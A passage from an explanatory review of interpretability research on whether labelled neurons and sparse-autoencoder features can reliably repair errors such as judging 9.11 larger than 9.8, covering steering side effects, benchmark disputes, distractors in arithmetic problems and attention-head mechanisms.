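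In the largest model, features from the trained and random versions had similar fuzzing scores, but the gap was wider in small models. The test could still detect meaningless features, since scores were close to chance when the researchers replaced the input for each token with new random numbers every time it occurred.

A plausible explanation is that many features respond to only one or a few tokens. Even a random network receives the same input each time a particular word appears, so a feature can respond reliably to that word. A label that names the word will then score well. Heap and colleagues found that features from random networks tended to respond to fewer tokens than features from trained networks. They tested SAE features, whereas Transluce's labels describe neurons, so the result does not apply directly to those labels. But it shows that a label can score well even when the feature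 only responds to a particular string of characters.

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, found features like this in Llama 3.1 8B, the base version of the model that Transluce studied. They used public SAEs with 32,768 features for each of the model's 32 layers, and labels written by another model. Some features behaved as expected. One, labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms", activated on mentions of coffee in English, German and Japanese. Raising its activation changed the model's stated favourite drink from a margarita to coffee.

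A feature in layer 29 labelled "references to coffee" responded to the characters "coff", including those in "coffin". When the researchers strongly lowered it, the model continued a sentence about a funeral with "casket" instead of "coffin", leaving the meaning intact. A feature labelled "Morocco" also responded to "morsel" and "morals".

The neurons in the "berry" case could be similar. If they respond to the letters "rs" in any context, suppressing them might change how the model processes the question even if the model never associated it with rupees.

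Two features with the same label can also behave differently. Ronge and colleagues found more than 150 features whose labels mention coffee. Three of them, in different layers, had the same label but responded to different words and had different effects when steered. The researchers also tested five coffee features from layer 18, using ten terms chosen to match each label. Most of these features did not respond most strongly to their own terms. One, labelled as concerning drinks such as wine and coffee, did not respond to "coffee" on its own but did respond to "cup of poison". Elsewhere in the model, a feature labelled as concerning climate change was active on almost 97% of tokens.

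The paper's examples show that an accurate-sounding label is not enough to establish what a feature does. Because the examples were selected, they do not show how common such failures are.

Transluce gives each neuron two labels, one for its positive activations and one for its negative activations. The two are often related, but if only one is biblical and the neuron's activation has the other sign, setting it to zero removes something the biblical label doesn't describe.

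### What else a change affects

Even an accurate label may describe only part of what a feature does. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) investigated this in Claude 3 Sonnet, a model long since replaced, by steering 29 features related to social bias and politics. The researchers multiplied each feature's direction by a factor between −20 and 20 and added the result to the model's activity.

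At steering strengths between −5 and 5, accuracy on two knowledge tests stayed fairly steady, but it fell sharply outside that range. Steering had unexpected effects even within that range. Raising a feature for awareness of gender bias increased the model's measured gender bias by 10% and its age bias by 13%. Raising a feature for anti-abortion views increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, compared with 3.9% for a feature specifically about immigration.

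Anthropic sampled only ten replies per question, so the smaller differences may be noise. Its researchers concluded that the text that activates a feature does not reliably predict how the feature affects the model's output. This is a problem for any repair that relies on feature labels, because researchers usually write the labels by looking at that text.

Suppression may have fewer side effects than this kind of steering. Steering can add a feature's direction even at tokens where the feature was inactive, whereas zeroing a neuron that is already close to zero changes almost nothing. The direct effects of suppression should therefore be limited to text that activates the neuron, although that would be nearly all text for a feature like the one labelled as climate change.

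The result also depends on the strength of the change. When Ronge and colleagues slightly raised a feature labelled as tennis, the model's favourite sport changed from baseball to soccer. It became tennis only when they doubled the setting. If the question had offered only baseball and soccer, the first result might have looked like successful control. A comparison of 9.8 and 9.11 also offers only two answers, so it could hide an unintended effect in the same way.

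### The dispute over AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) measured on a larger scale how well labelled features work. It sampled 500 SAE feature labels for each of two layers in two small Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. It then tested how well several methods could detect the labelled concept in text, and how well they could make the model include the concept while following an unrelated instruction.

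For the second task, a language model gave each reply a score of 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept (*c*), following the instruction (*i*) and writing fluently (*f*). The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three:

score = 3 / (1/*c* + 1/*i* + 1/*f*)

If any of the three is 0, the overall score is 0. A reply that discusses the concept at length but ignores the instruction therefore scores 0.

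The detection score in the table is the chance that a method ranks a text containing the concept above one without it, so guessing would give 0.5. Both scores are averages over the four layers.

| Method | How it steers the model | Detection (0–1) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Asks the model to include the concept | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | Trains a small set of added weights | – | 0.615 |
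| Difference in means | Adds the average activity with the concept minus the average without it | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, feature chosen by label | Adds the feature's direction | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, feature chosen by examples | Adds the feature's direction | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Prompting and LoRA were much better at steering than SAE features, and even the simple difference in means did better. The last two rows help distinguish how reliable the labels are from how well the features steer. When Wu and colleagues ignored the labels and chose whichever feature best distinguished examples with the concept from examples without it, detection improved greatly. This suggests that the label had often led them to a poor feature when a better one was available. But the features chosen this way were no better at steering, so a feature can respond reliably to a concept without giving researchers much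 control over whether the model writes about it.

Wu and colleagues partly blamed the automatic labels, which tend to describe particular words and miss broader ideas. They suggested that better labelling methods, such as the one Choi and colleagues developed, might improve the results.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argued that the benchmark was unfair to SAEs. They replaced the machine-written labels with tags, such as "baseball", that people had added to posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums. They counted a feature as predicting a particular tag for a post if the share of the post's tokens on which it was active exceeded a threshold.

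They then excluded rare tags, as well as features that seemed to have little effect on the model's output, and kept the 50 best matches between features and tags in each forum. For each match, they steered Gemma-2-9B at 20 different strengths on 20 instructions. In one example, they asked how to say "good evening" in French while raising a feature matched with alcohol. The model answered "Bonsoir", then advised the user to drink responsibly. The reply scored 1 on fluency and 2 on each of the other measures, or 1.5 overall.

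On several forums, the features scored about as well as LoRA did in AxBench (roughly 0.6 on this model), but still worse than prompting.

The two papers disagree mostly because they tested different features. Wu and colleagues sampled from all the labelled features, while Jørgensen and Hansen tested the best matches they could find. When Jørgensen and Hansen tried 100 random features with the original labels, the scores were about as low as in AxBench. The features their method selected scored higher than random ones even with the original labels, so choosing better features accounted for some of the improvement.

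The concepts were also simpler. Prompting scored higher with the new tags than with the old labels, and LoRA might have too. But Jørgensen and Hansen used LoRA's score from AxBench and did not train LoRA on the new tags, so their claim that SAEs nearly match LoRA is not based on a direct comparison.

They also stated that AxBench used a single steering strength for all features, but the AxBench paper describes choosing the best strength separately for each concept. A shared strength therefore cannot explain the low scores.

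Together, the papers suggest that some SAE features give good control, but choosing features by their machine-written labels is unreliable. Transluce also chose neurons by machine-written labels, but it suppressed 500 at once, so a few wrong labels may have mattered less. Both papers are only indirect evidence about Transluce's repair, because they tested whether steering could add a concept to a reply, not whether suppression could remove the cause of an error. Jørgensen and Hansen also tried Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model in Transluce's experiment, and could not steer it well with their method.

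### When a model returns to the original task

Steering can also fail when a model starts to follow it and then returns to the original task. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain how to do things such as calculate a probability. As each model answered, they raised an unrelated SAE feature at every token, with the strength set so that first attempts would score about 30 out of 100.

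When steered, Llama-3.3-70B interrupted itself with a phrase such as "wait, that's not right" and started again in 7.4% of 4,877 replies. In 3.8% of all replies, the last attempt was better than the first. The other four models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, managed this less than 1% of the time. Without steering, none of the models restarted in 7,892 trials.

Some of this recovery comes from the text the model has already written. Without steering, Llama-3.3-70B corrected itself 7% to 13.5% of the time when given the beginning of an off-topic answer. But the text alone did not fully explain why the model stayed on topic after a correction, since the steering was still active.

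Self-correction probably had little effect on Transluce's repair, because small models rarely corrected themselves and a comparison of two decimals needs only a short answer. It matters more for large models that reason at length. They might undo the effect of an intervention after a few sentences, so researchers need to examine the complete answer as well as the first predicted token.

### Whether neurons are the wrong unit

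Transluce suppressed neurons rather than SAE features. Many researchers would consider neurons a poor choice because each one can respond to several unrelated things. They would expect a behaviour to involve far more neurons than SAE features, and they would expect suppressing neurons to be less precise.

Arora and colleagues tested this on verbs that have to agree with their subjects. They measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb remained when they kept a chosen set of neurons and replaced all the others with their average activations:

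faithfulness = (*L*ₖ − *L*₀) / (*L*ₐ − *L*₀)

Here *L* is the correct verb's lead in logits with only the chosen neurons (*L*ₖ), no neurons (*L*₀) or all neurons (*L*ₐ) working normally. As an invented example, if the lead is 4.0 with all neurons, 0 with none and 3.8 with the chosen set, the faithfulness is 0.95. The researchers also ran the reverse test, replacing only the chosen neurons, which should remove most of the preference for the correct verb.

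Earlier comparisons often measured the MLP's output, where the contributions of many neurons are mixed together. When Arora and colleagues measured the neurons' own activations, they needed about a hundredth as many units. With their refined attribution method, neurons did about as well as the same number of SAE features.

Steering neurons with suitable labels could also change answers in predictable ways. For the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the researchers divided 23 neurons into six groups by their descriptions. Steering each group changed the model's top answer, except for the group labelled "state". This is weaker evidence than the verb experiment, because they chose the steering strength separately for each group and the groups came from a single question.

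These results answer the general objection to neurons. They do not show that every neuron has only one function, so suppressing neurons as a repair can still have side effects.

### Checks for a repair

The failures above suggest four checks for any repair that suppresses labelled neurons or features. The table shows how they apply to "berry" and to decimals.

| Check | "Berry" | Decimals |
|---|---|---|
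| Fresh examples | Words with zero, one, two and three *r*s | New pairs and wordings, including pairs where the longer number is larger |
| Matched controls | Unrelated neurons that are equally active on the question | Unrelated neurons that are equally active on the comparison |
| Related tasks | Counting other letters; spelling the word | Sorting and subtracting decimals |
| Unrelated abilities | Converting rupees; facts about Indian cities | Quoting the Bible; calculating dates |

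Testing a repair on fresh examples matters because researchers make many choices while developing it, such as which neurons to suppress and how strongly. They should settle these choices before seeing the test questions. In AxBench, Wu and colleagues used half of the instructions to choose the steering strength and the other half to measure the result.

McKenzie and colleagues zeroed 26 features that seemed to be involved in self-correction, and the share of replies with a restart fell from 7.4% to 5.5%. Suppressing random features caused no such fall, and suppressing the original 26 also reduced self-correction on prompts that had not been used to find them. The researchers were cautious about what the features did, because the automatic labels were unreliable and about half of the features were more active when the model was on topic.

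Another useful comparison is between suppression and a simple change to the prompt, such as stating that 9.8 and 9.11 are decimals. If changing the prompt works better, suppression may still help explain the error, but it has little practical value as a repair.

Testing related tasks shows how far the benefit of suppressing a feature extends. If suppression corrects the model's answer to "Which is bigger?" but the model still sorts the same numbers wrongly, suppression may have made the model favor one reply without improving how it handles decimals.

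Side effects are the hardest to check, because nobody can test every ability. General tests can miss them. In Anthropic's study, steering changed bias scores at strengths that barely affected scores on knowledge tests. A more sensitive method would be to run the model on a large, varied collection of text with and without suppression, then examine the passages where its predictions change most. Researchers could write further tests based on those passages, even those with no apparent connection to the features' labels.

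## How unrelated meanings and sentences disturb arithmetic

The symbols in an arithmetic problem may evoke an unrelated meaning, as 9.11 evokes the September 11 attacks, or the prompt may contain an irrelevant sentence, such as a remark about the weather in a question about apples. Either might add a competing signal that pushes the model towards a particular wrong answer, or make the model worse at the calculation in general, which would cause errors with no connection to the unrelated material.

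### Sums written in misleading words

In *Semantic Deception*, De Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues (2025) wrote simple additions in invented notations. Each prompt began with a dictionary that gave a new symbol for every digit and for the plus and equals signs. The model then had to translate a sum written in these symbols and solve it.

In one prompt, the sum looked like a question about France:

| Symbol | what | is | the | capital | of | France | , | answer | in | one | word |
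|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | 3 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 5 | + | 6 | 0 | 7 | 1 | = |

The symbols translate to 34825 + 6071, which equals 40896. In the new notation, where "studio" stands for 9, the answer is "is answer the studio ,". The researchers accepted the answer in either form. A model that replied "Paris" had responded to the sentence instead of adding the numbers.

They used the same five additions at every level of misleading meaning, so the arithmetic never became harder. Each model attempted each addition ten times per level, and the table shows how many of those 50 answers were correct.

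| Level | What the symbols look like | GPT-4o | o1 | DeepSeek v3 | DeepSeek r1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Meaningless strings of letters | 94% | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| 2 | Unconnected words | 90% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| 3 | A statement | 82% | 100% | 100% | 82% |
| 4a | A request for a longer text | 60% | 100% | 94% | 60% |
| 4b | A question with a one-word answer | 40% | 94% | 88% | 40% |

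OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's r1 are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length in writing before they answer. The four models date from late 2024 and early 2025.

Most errors were wrong totals. The models rarely answered the misleading sentence instead of the sum, for example with "Paris". GPT-4o never did, even at level 4b, where it got 60% of the sums wrong. Only the two reasoning models did, o1 in 6% of its answers at level 4b and r1 in 10%. In another 16% of cases at that level, r1 gave no proper answer to the sum.

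De Leeuw and colleagues suggest that written reasoning may make the problem worse, because the model repeats the misleading words as it works. That could explain why only reasoning models answered the sentences. But o1 was the most accurate of the four models, so written reasoning cannot be harmful overall.

The results for GPT-4o and r1 need checking. Their accuracy is identical at four of the five levels, which is unlikely for two unrelated models. Accuracy fell from 90% to 82% for both models between level 2 and level 3, yet the paper reports a p-value of 0.044 for GPT-4o and 0.44 for r1 on that step. One model's results may have been copied into the other's row by mistake.

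Even if both sets of results are right, five additions per level is very few. If a model went from always solving one of them to never solving it, its accuracy would drop by 20 percentage points, which is the whole difference between levels 4a and 4b for GPT-4o. Repeating each prompt ten times does not make up for the small number of sentences.

Some sentences also contained instructions, such as "Answer in one word". This could lead a model to skip writing out the translation and the carrying, and without those steps it will make more mistakes. De Leeuw and colleagues acknowledge that such wording might test something other than the handling of symbols. Such an instruction could explain why GPT-4o always attempted the sum but often got it wrong.

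The lower levels are more informative about the 9.11 question. At level 2, every symbol was an ordinary word with its own associations, yet the models did about as well as with meaningless strings. The statements at level 3 also had little or no clear effect. Accuracy fell substantially only when the words formed a request. The associations of individual symbols therefore seem to do much less harm than a sentence-long request to do something else.

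The researchers also tried a few level 4 sentences on o3, a later OpenAI reasoning model. In the example they show, o3 recognised the sum behind the question about France but answered 9496, and the published summary of its reasoning mentioned Paris. This is only one reply, but it fits the main pattern, in which the model attempts the right task but gets the wrong total.

### Irrelevant sentences in word problems

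GSM-IC, a test from 2023, consists of problems from GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, with one irrelevant sentence added to each. Models of the time were much less accurate on these problems than on the originals. They did better when the prompt told them to ignore irrelevant information, or when researchers sampled several solutions and took the most common answer.

*GSM-Symbolic* (2024) introduced GSM-NoOp, whose distractors contain numbers and seem relevant. In an invented example, a question asks how many apples two people picked and mentions that five of the apples were small. A model that subtracts the five has misunderstood the question, even if its subtraction is correct. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* classes such errors as a failure to recognise which numbers are relevant, separate from calculation errors.

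These tests gave researchers little control over how many distractors a problem contained or how they related to the rest of it. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) addressed this with GSM-DC, which builds each problem from a diagram of quantities and the relations between them. GSM-DC picks a path through the diagram that leads to the answer, then adds distractors, which may depend on quantities in the path but never affect them.

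One of their problems asks how many Meat Markets there are on the Arts Campus:

| Statement | Value | Needed? |
|---|---|---|
| The Arts Campus has 3 T&T Supermarkets | 3 | Yes |
| The Engineering Campus has 4 T&T Supermarkets | 4 | No |
| The Science Park has 1 more Zion Market than the Arts Campus has T&T Supermarkets | 3 + 1 = 4 | Yes |
| The Arts Campus has as many Seafood Supermarkets as the other three Arts Campus and Science Park quantities together | 3 + 4 + 1 = 8, or 3 | No |
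| The Arts Campus has 4 times as many Meat Markets as the Science Park has Zion Markets | 4 × 4 = 16, or 1 | Yes |

The benchmark keeps only the remainder after division by 5, so 16 becomes 1 and 8 becomes 3. This keeps the numbers small, so that mistakes with large numbers do not affect the results.

Yang and colleagues gave six models problems with 1 to 15 distractors, with 100 problems for each combination of length and distractor count. They counted a solution as correct only if every written equation was right and used quantities the model had already defined. On five-step problems, Grok-3-Beta fell from 43% with one distractor to 19% with fifteen, and GPT-4.1 fell from 26% to 2%. The final answers held up better than the working, partly because the models were prompted to follow a strict format.

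The researchers describe the error rate as roughly proportional to *m*^δ, where *m* is the number of distractors and δ measures how sensitive the model is to them. For Grok-3-Beta, they report that δ rises from about 0.11 on two-step problems to 0.49 on five-step problems. But with δ = 0.49, going from 1 to 15 distractors should multiply the error rate by

15⁰·⁴⁹ ≈ 3.8

Grok's error rate on five-step problems rose from 57% to 81%, a factor of only 1.4. The formula cannot hold over this whole range, because it would put the error rate above 100%, but the drop in accuracy is clear without it.

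Distractors can lead a model to use the wrong quantities or to miscalculate with the right ones. To separate the two errors, Yang and colleagues trained a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, on problems without distractors and tested it on problems with them. On problems of up to 15 steps, the model used the right quantities in 41.3% of solutions, and in 35.9% of all solutions it also got the arithmetic right. It therefore used the wrong quantities in 58.7% of solutions, which made up more than nine-tenths of its failures, and miscalculated with the right quantities in only 5.4%.

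The researchers nevertheless conclude that distractors also disturb the arithmetic, because a version trained with distractors made fewer purely arithmetical errors, which appeared in 1.5% of its solutions. But that version was trained on different problems and may just have become better at this kind of sum. A more direct test would compare one model's arithmetical errors on the same problems with and without distractors.

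The model became much less vulnerable to distractors when its training data included problems full of difficult ones. Its accuracy on distracting problems of up to 15 steps rose from 35.9% to 78.0%, while its accuracy on problems without distractors stayed at about 82%. Sensitivity to irrelevant text is therefore not inherent to these models, at least on problems that resemble the training data.

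### Reasoning models and distractors

*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven reasoning models could ignore irrelevant text on eleven benchmarks, including the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for school students. The added text was a random document, an unrelated chat history, or a passage that another model had written to resemble the question without helping to answer it.

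The table shows accuracy on the AIME problems.

| Model | No distractor | Random document | Unrelated chat | Similar passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.7% | 81.3% | 83.3% | 83.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73.3% | 63.2% | 66.7% | 70.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 76.0% | 69.8% | 69.3% | 41.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 93.0% | 86.7% | 85.4% | 90.0% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 82.7% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 59.3% |
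| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 56.0% | 46.2% | 47.3% | 45.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 41.0% | 31.1% | 30.8% | 26.7% |

Every model did worse with every kind of distractor. Even random documents unrelated to the problem lowered scores by 6 to 23 percentage points. The effect of similarity to the question varied by model. A passage that resembled the question was the most harmful distractor for DeepSeek-R1, but it harmed both Gemini models and gpt-oss-120b less than a random document did.

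The paper's headline figure, a fall of up to 80%, is the largest drop in any model's average score across all eleven benchmarks. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B had this drop when given passages that resembled the question. The average is a harmonic mean, so the lowest scores affect it most, and this model scored 0.8% on one test of tool use. Its AIME score fell by about a third.

Across the benchmarks, when the distractor was more similar to the question, the models reasoned at greater length but were right less often. Distractor length alone did not make their reasoning longer, so Lee and colleagues infer that the models used the extra words to work through material they had mistaken for useful information.

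The researchers also looked at attention during simple sums with misleading text added. One prompt mentions a cat and a dog, then adds that there is a 46% probability that they have certain weights. Qwen3-4B-Thinking attended more to the irrelevant part when it got such a question wrong. This is only a correlation, and the model might attend more to the distractor because it is already uncertain how to proceed.

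Instructions and ordinary fine-tuning on noisy examples helped little. With a random document in the prompt, Qwen3-4B scored 18.7% on AIME with no remedy, 15.3% with special instructions and 11.3% after fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, raised the score to 27.7%. Adding a reward for picking out the useful information raised it only to 28.8%.

AIME problems require long chains of reasoning, so these results provide little evidence about whether the distractors affected individual sums. But they show that a model can lose accuracy because of text that contains no alternative answer and no quantity it could plausibly use by mistake. At least some of the errors must therefore have a cause other than choosing the wrong numbers.

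### How models promote words they have just read

Repetition is one source of competing signals. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, found that language models raise the logit of almost any token that has already appeared in the prompt, an effect they call contextual entrainment. If "Japan is in Asia" comes before a question about which continent Greece is on, "Asia" becomes a more likely answer. The single word "Asia" has a similar effect. Even an unrelated word such as "Promotion" becomes more likely when it comes before the question, although it could not be the answer.

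A large relative increase in a token's probability can still leave the answer unchanged. The irrelevant tokens usually started with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, and the added text multiplied these by 10 to 100. Even a token that started at 1 in 1,000 and became 100 times more likely would have a probability of only about 10%. Entrainment is most likely to cause errors when the model was already close to choosing the repeated token.

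Niu and colleagues traced the effect to attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B. They searched for the smallest set of heads that reduced the effect when switched off, and usually needed 3% to 10% of the model's 1,024 heads. For questions about capital cities, they needed 36 heads. With irrelevant text in the prompt, the distracting token ranked about 38th on average among the model's predictions. Switching off those 36 heads moved it to about 1,290th, close to its rank of about 1,757th without the distracting text.

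Switching off the heads that promote repeated tokens did not harm simple arithmetic. The right answer stayed among the model's top three predictions for every sum tested. These heads therefore do not appear essential for calculation.

The researchers concluded that different kinds of question use different entrainment heads, but Zheng and Shi (2026) found more overlap in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*. They searched the same model for entrainment heads across 19 kinds of relation, such as countries and their capitals. Intervening on the heads found by searching all the relations together reduced entrainment slightly more, on average, than intervening on heads found for each relation separately. This makes it more plausible that the same heads also promote irrelevant numbers in arithmetic problems, though neither team tested that.

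Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, tested how whole sentences added to the prompt affect 26 models. Larger models were less likely to repeat an added sentence, but the added text had a greater effect on the probabilities they gave to answers that were not in the prompt. Repeating the added text and being distracted by it therefore seem to be partly separate problems.

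Entrainment can explain why a model answers with a number from an irrelevant sentence. It explains much less about why a model gives a total that appears nowhere in the prompt, as o3 did. It also does not obviously favour 9.11 over 9.8, because a question that compares them contains both.

### How the right answer loses support

A competing answer can overtake the right one even when the right answer's logit stays the same. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) investigated why irrelevant text often lowers that logit as well. In their main example, they placed different texts before "The capital of Germany is" and measured how the logit of the right answer, "Berlin", changed.

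| Added text | Change in the logit of "Berlin" |
|---|---|
| "Germany's capital city is Berlin." | +4.8 |
| "The capital of France is Paris." | +1.8 |
| "Calculator." | −0.2 |
| "Computers are useful." | −1.1 |
| "Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently." | −2.3 |
| "The capital of Germany is Munich." | −2.6 |

When the logit of "Berlin" falls by 1.1, its odds against any other token fall to about a third, if that token's logit stays the same. The longer sentence about computers reduces these odds to about a tenth. Its effect is nearly as large as that of the false statement about Munich, even though it suggests no other city.

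The researchers looked for attention heads that paid attention to the irrelevant text and also gave less support to the right answer when that text was present. They call these intrusion heads. They divided each head's output into two parts:

output = *P* + *U*

*P* comes from the added distractor text and *U* from everything else, including the question. In the example, *P* made words such as "Computers" more likely but had almost no direct effect on "Berlin", the right answer. Support for "Berlin" fell mainly because *U* contributed less to it.

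A head has a fixed amount of attention, so attending to the added text can leave less for the question. This seems to explain only part of the weaker contribution. In Llama-3.1-8B, almost all of the attention that the heads gave to a short distractor came from the marker at the start of the text, where models often place unneeded attention. The largest loss of support came from the last position in the prompt, whose activity earlier layers had already altered.

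The sentence's meaning may also matter less than the example suggests. When the researchers compared irrelevant sentences with neutral filler of the same length, the distractor's words were still more likely to appear, but the right answer's loss of support was much smaller. Having more text before the question may therefore explain a good part of that loss.

The intrusion heads also cause only part of the disturbance, though they matter more than most heads. When the researchers gave 20 of them in Llama-3.1-8B the outputs they would have had without the added text, this restored about 24% of the support the right answer had lost to short distractors. Doing the same for 20 random heads restored about 2%.

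The intrusion heads do not seem to be the heads that Niu and colleagues found. None of the top 20 intrusion heads in Llama-3.1-8B was among the 36 entrainment heads for capital cities. The two groups are therefore different, but they could still be related, because chance alone would produce an overlap of less than one head.

### Masking the intrusion heads on arithmetic problems

Kukreja and colleagues then blocked about ten intrusion heads, roughly 1% of each model's total, from reading the added text when the model predicted its next token. They had chosen these heads using factual questions, leaving out any that help the model use relevant information, and kept the same ones for the arithmetic tests.

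This masking has two effects. It removes *P*, and because the head's attention must still add up to 1, it strengthens what remains. If the head had been giving a share *a* of its attention to the added text, its output becomes

*U* / (1 − *a*)

A head that gave 20% of its attention to the distractor would therefore have its remaining contribution multiplied by 1.25.

On GSM-IC, masking recovered an average of 58.5% of the accuracy that distractors had cost. This figure comes from two models.

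| Model | No distractor | Distractor | Distractor, heads masked | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 66% | 38% | 51% | 46.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64% | 47% | 59% | 70.6% |

For Llama, the distractor lowered accuracy by 17 percentage points, and masking restored 12 of them, or 70.6% of the loss. On GSM-DC, masking recovered 57.3% of the loss. Masking the top 20 heads, including some that the model uses for relevant information, recovered less than 30% on both tests. The improvement therefore depends on which heads the researchers mask, and masking more of them can reduce it.

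As the model wrote its solution, the researchers patched the last position, replacing its activity with activity from a run without the distractor. This recovered 96.7% of the loss on GSM-DC and 108.8% on GSM-IC, where the patched models did slightly better than they had without distractors. But the patch carries over much of what the model has already computed in the undistracted run, so a high recovery is unsurprising. Patching also requires a version of the problem without the distractor, which could be given to the model directly.

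Masking may not help with arithmetic for the reason the Berlin example suggests. On factual questions, short distractors lowered the right answer's logit in Llama-3.1-8B by an average of 1.45, and masking ten heads raised it by only 0.009. Yet masking the same number of heads recovered most of the model's lost accuracy on GSM-IC. The model predicts many tokens when it solves a word problem, so small effects could add up. The distractors in these problems also resemble the relevant sentences, and masking may mainly stop the model from using the wrong numbers.

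How masking works matters for the 9.11 dispute. If it helps the model choose which numbers to use, its success on word problems is not evidence about a comparison in which every number is relevant. If it restores the question's contribution, a similar weakening of that contribution could also affect a comparison or a sum. Researchers would need to count how many of the corrected solutions had originally used an irrelevant quantity and how many had contained a miscalculation.

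### Arithmetic features in other contexts

An association could also disturb a sum if the model uses some of the same internal features for both. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic described such sharing in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They studied how the model adds 36 and 59 and found features for particular combinations of final digits, including one that was active when the model added a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9.

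The same feature was active in text with no written sum. One example was a reference to a scientific journal, where the model had to predict the year of publication. Volume 36 of an annual journal that began in 1960 should date from

1959 + 36 = 1995

which again combines a 9 and a 6. The model had apparently reused part of its method for addition to predict a date.

This feature could easily get a label that hides its numerical role, as with the date feature that Goodfire found in GPT-2. The same may be true of the Bible and date neurons in the 9.11 case.

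Shared features could also let an association interfere with arithmetic, for example if a number in a sum evoked a date and the date activated features that favour the wrong digits. In the journal example, predicting the year required addition, so the feature's activity there is not evidence of interference. To show interference, researchers would have to find the feature active when the task did not require it, and show that suppressing it improved the answer.

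### When the number itself evokes the association

In the studies of distractors, a sentence about computers occupies its own tokens, so researchers can delete it or stop certain heads from attending to it. But when a model compares 9.8 and 9.11, the tokens that may evoke a date or a verse also give the number, so a head that could not attend to them would lose the number as well.

*Semantic Deception* comes closer to the 9.11 case, because the misleading meaning belongs to the symbols in the sum. But the model has to keep translating those symbols into numbers using a dictionary in the prompt, whereas the digits in 9.11 have their usual values and need no translation. A model could struggle with an unfamiliar code and still have no trouble with a familiar number that is also a famous date.

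Kukreja and colleagues found that the MLPs add information about words related to an irrelevant word, even when it doesn't help answer the question. At "Computers", for example, the model's activity also favours words associated with computers. This result does resemble the first step of the association account, and it makes it quite plausible that "9.11" activates ideas about dates during a question about decimals.

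There is less evidence that this kind of associated information affects the answer. When the researchers removed it from the outputs of heads that copy words from the distractor, the right answer's logit changed by less than 0.03 in all five models they tested. Associated ideas can evidently be active without having much effect on the answer, at least through these heads.

Associations could also do harm by weakening the question's contribution. Activity unrelated to the comparison could reduce the support for 9.8 until a slight existing preference for 9.11 decided the answer. This could happen even if the model did not read 9.11 as a verse and the association did not favour 11 over 8. This explanation is close to the idea that suppressing any sufficiently noisy activity might help, and nobody has yet tested it on numbers that carry their own associations.

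## Which error patterns would tell the explanations apart

A wrong answer on 9.8 and 9.11 is weak evidence for any one explanation, because nearly all of them predict it. Other pairs are more informative. For example, a model that reads the numbers as dates should do better on 40.8 and 40.11, because 40 can't be a day or a month.

### Predictions for eight comparisons

The table shows whether a model would answer correctly if it followed each reading whenever the numbers fit that reading, and otherwise compared them correctly as decimals.

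| Pair | Date | Chapter and verse | Software version | Whole number after the point | More digits means larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8 and 9.11 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| 9.8 and 9.7 | Right | Right | Right | Right | No preference |
| 9.8 and 9.85 | Right | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| 9.80 and 9.11 | Right | Right | Right | Right | No preference |
| 3.4 and 3.25 | Wrong if the month comes first | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
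| 40.8 and 40.11 | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| 160.8 and 160.11 | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| 9.8 kg and 9.11 kg | Right | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong |

The reasons are as follows:

- **9.8 and 9.11:** Day, month, verse or release 11 comes after 8, 11 is the larger whole number, and 9.11 has more digits.
- **9.8 and 9.7:** 8 comes after 7 and is also larger, so only the digit count gives no answer.
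- **9.8 and 9.85:** No date contains an 85 and no ninth chapter in the Bible has 85 verses, while the other three readings favour 9.85, which is correct.
- **9.80 and 9.11:** 80 is also impossible as a day, a month or a verse of a ninth chapter, and it is larger than 11 as a whole number.
- **3.4 and 3.25:** 25 March comes after 4 March, but a reader who puts the day first finds no month 25. Several books of the Bible have a verse 3:25.
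- **40.8 and 40.11:** These cannot be dates, but Isaiah has verses 40:8 and 40:11.
- **160.8 and 160.11:** Psalms has the most chapters of any book, with about 150, whereas a version number can be any size.
- **9.8 kg and 9.11 kg:** A weight is not a date, verse or version, but a model can still read the .11 as eleven.

Three of the eight pairs cannot separate the explanations, because none of them predicts an error on those pairs. Perfect accuracy on pairs with one decimal digit each, such as 9.8 and 9.7, would be consistent with every explanation. These pairs are still a useful check, since a model that gets them wrong must have some other problem.

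Kilograms make a better test than money because people normally write $9.80 rather than $9.8, and the extra zero removes the conflict by itself. The University of Melbourne's *Summary of Misconceptions about Decimal Numbers* describes students who think of 4.8 as 4 dollars and 80 cents and compare such numbers correctly with little understanding of decimals. A unit may also weaken an irrelevant reading without removing it. When Marjieh and colleagues stated a number's type, the influence of digit strings shrank but did not disappear.

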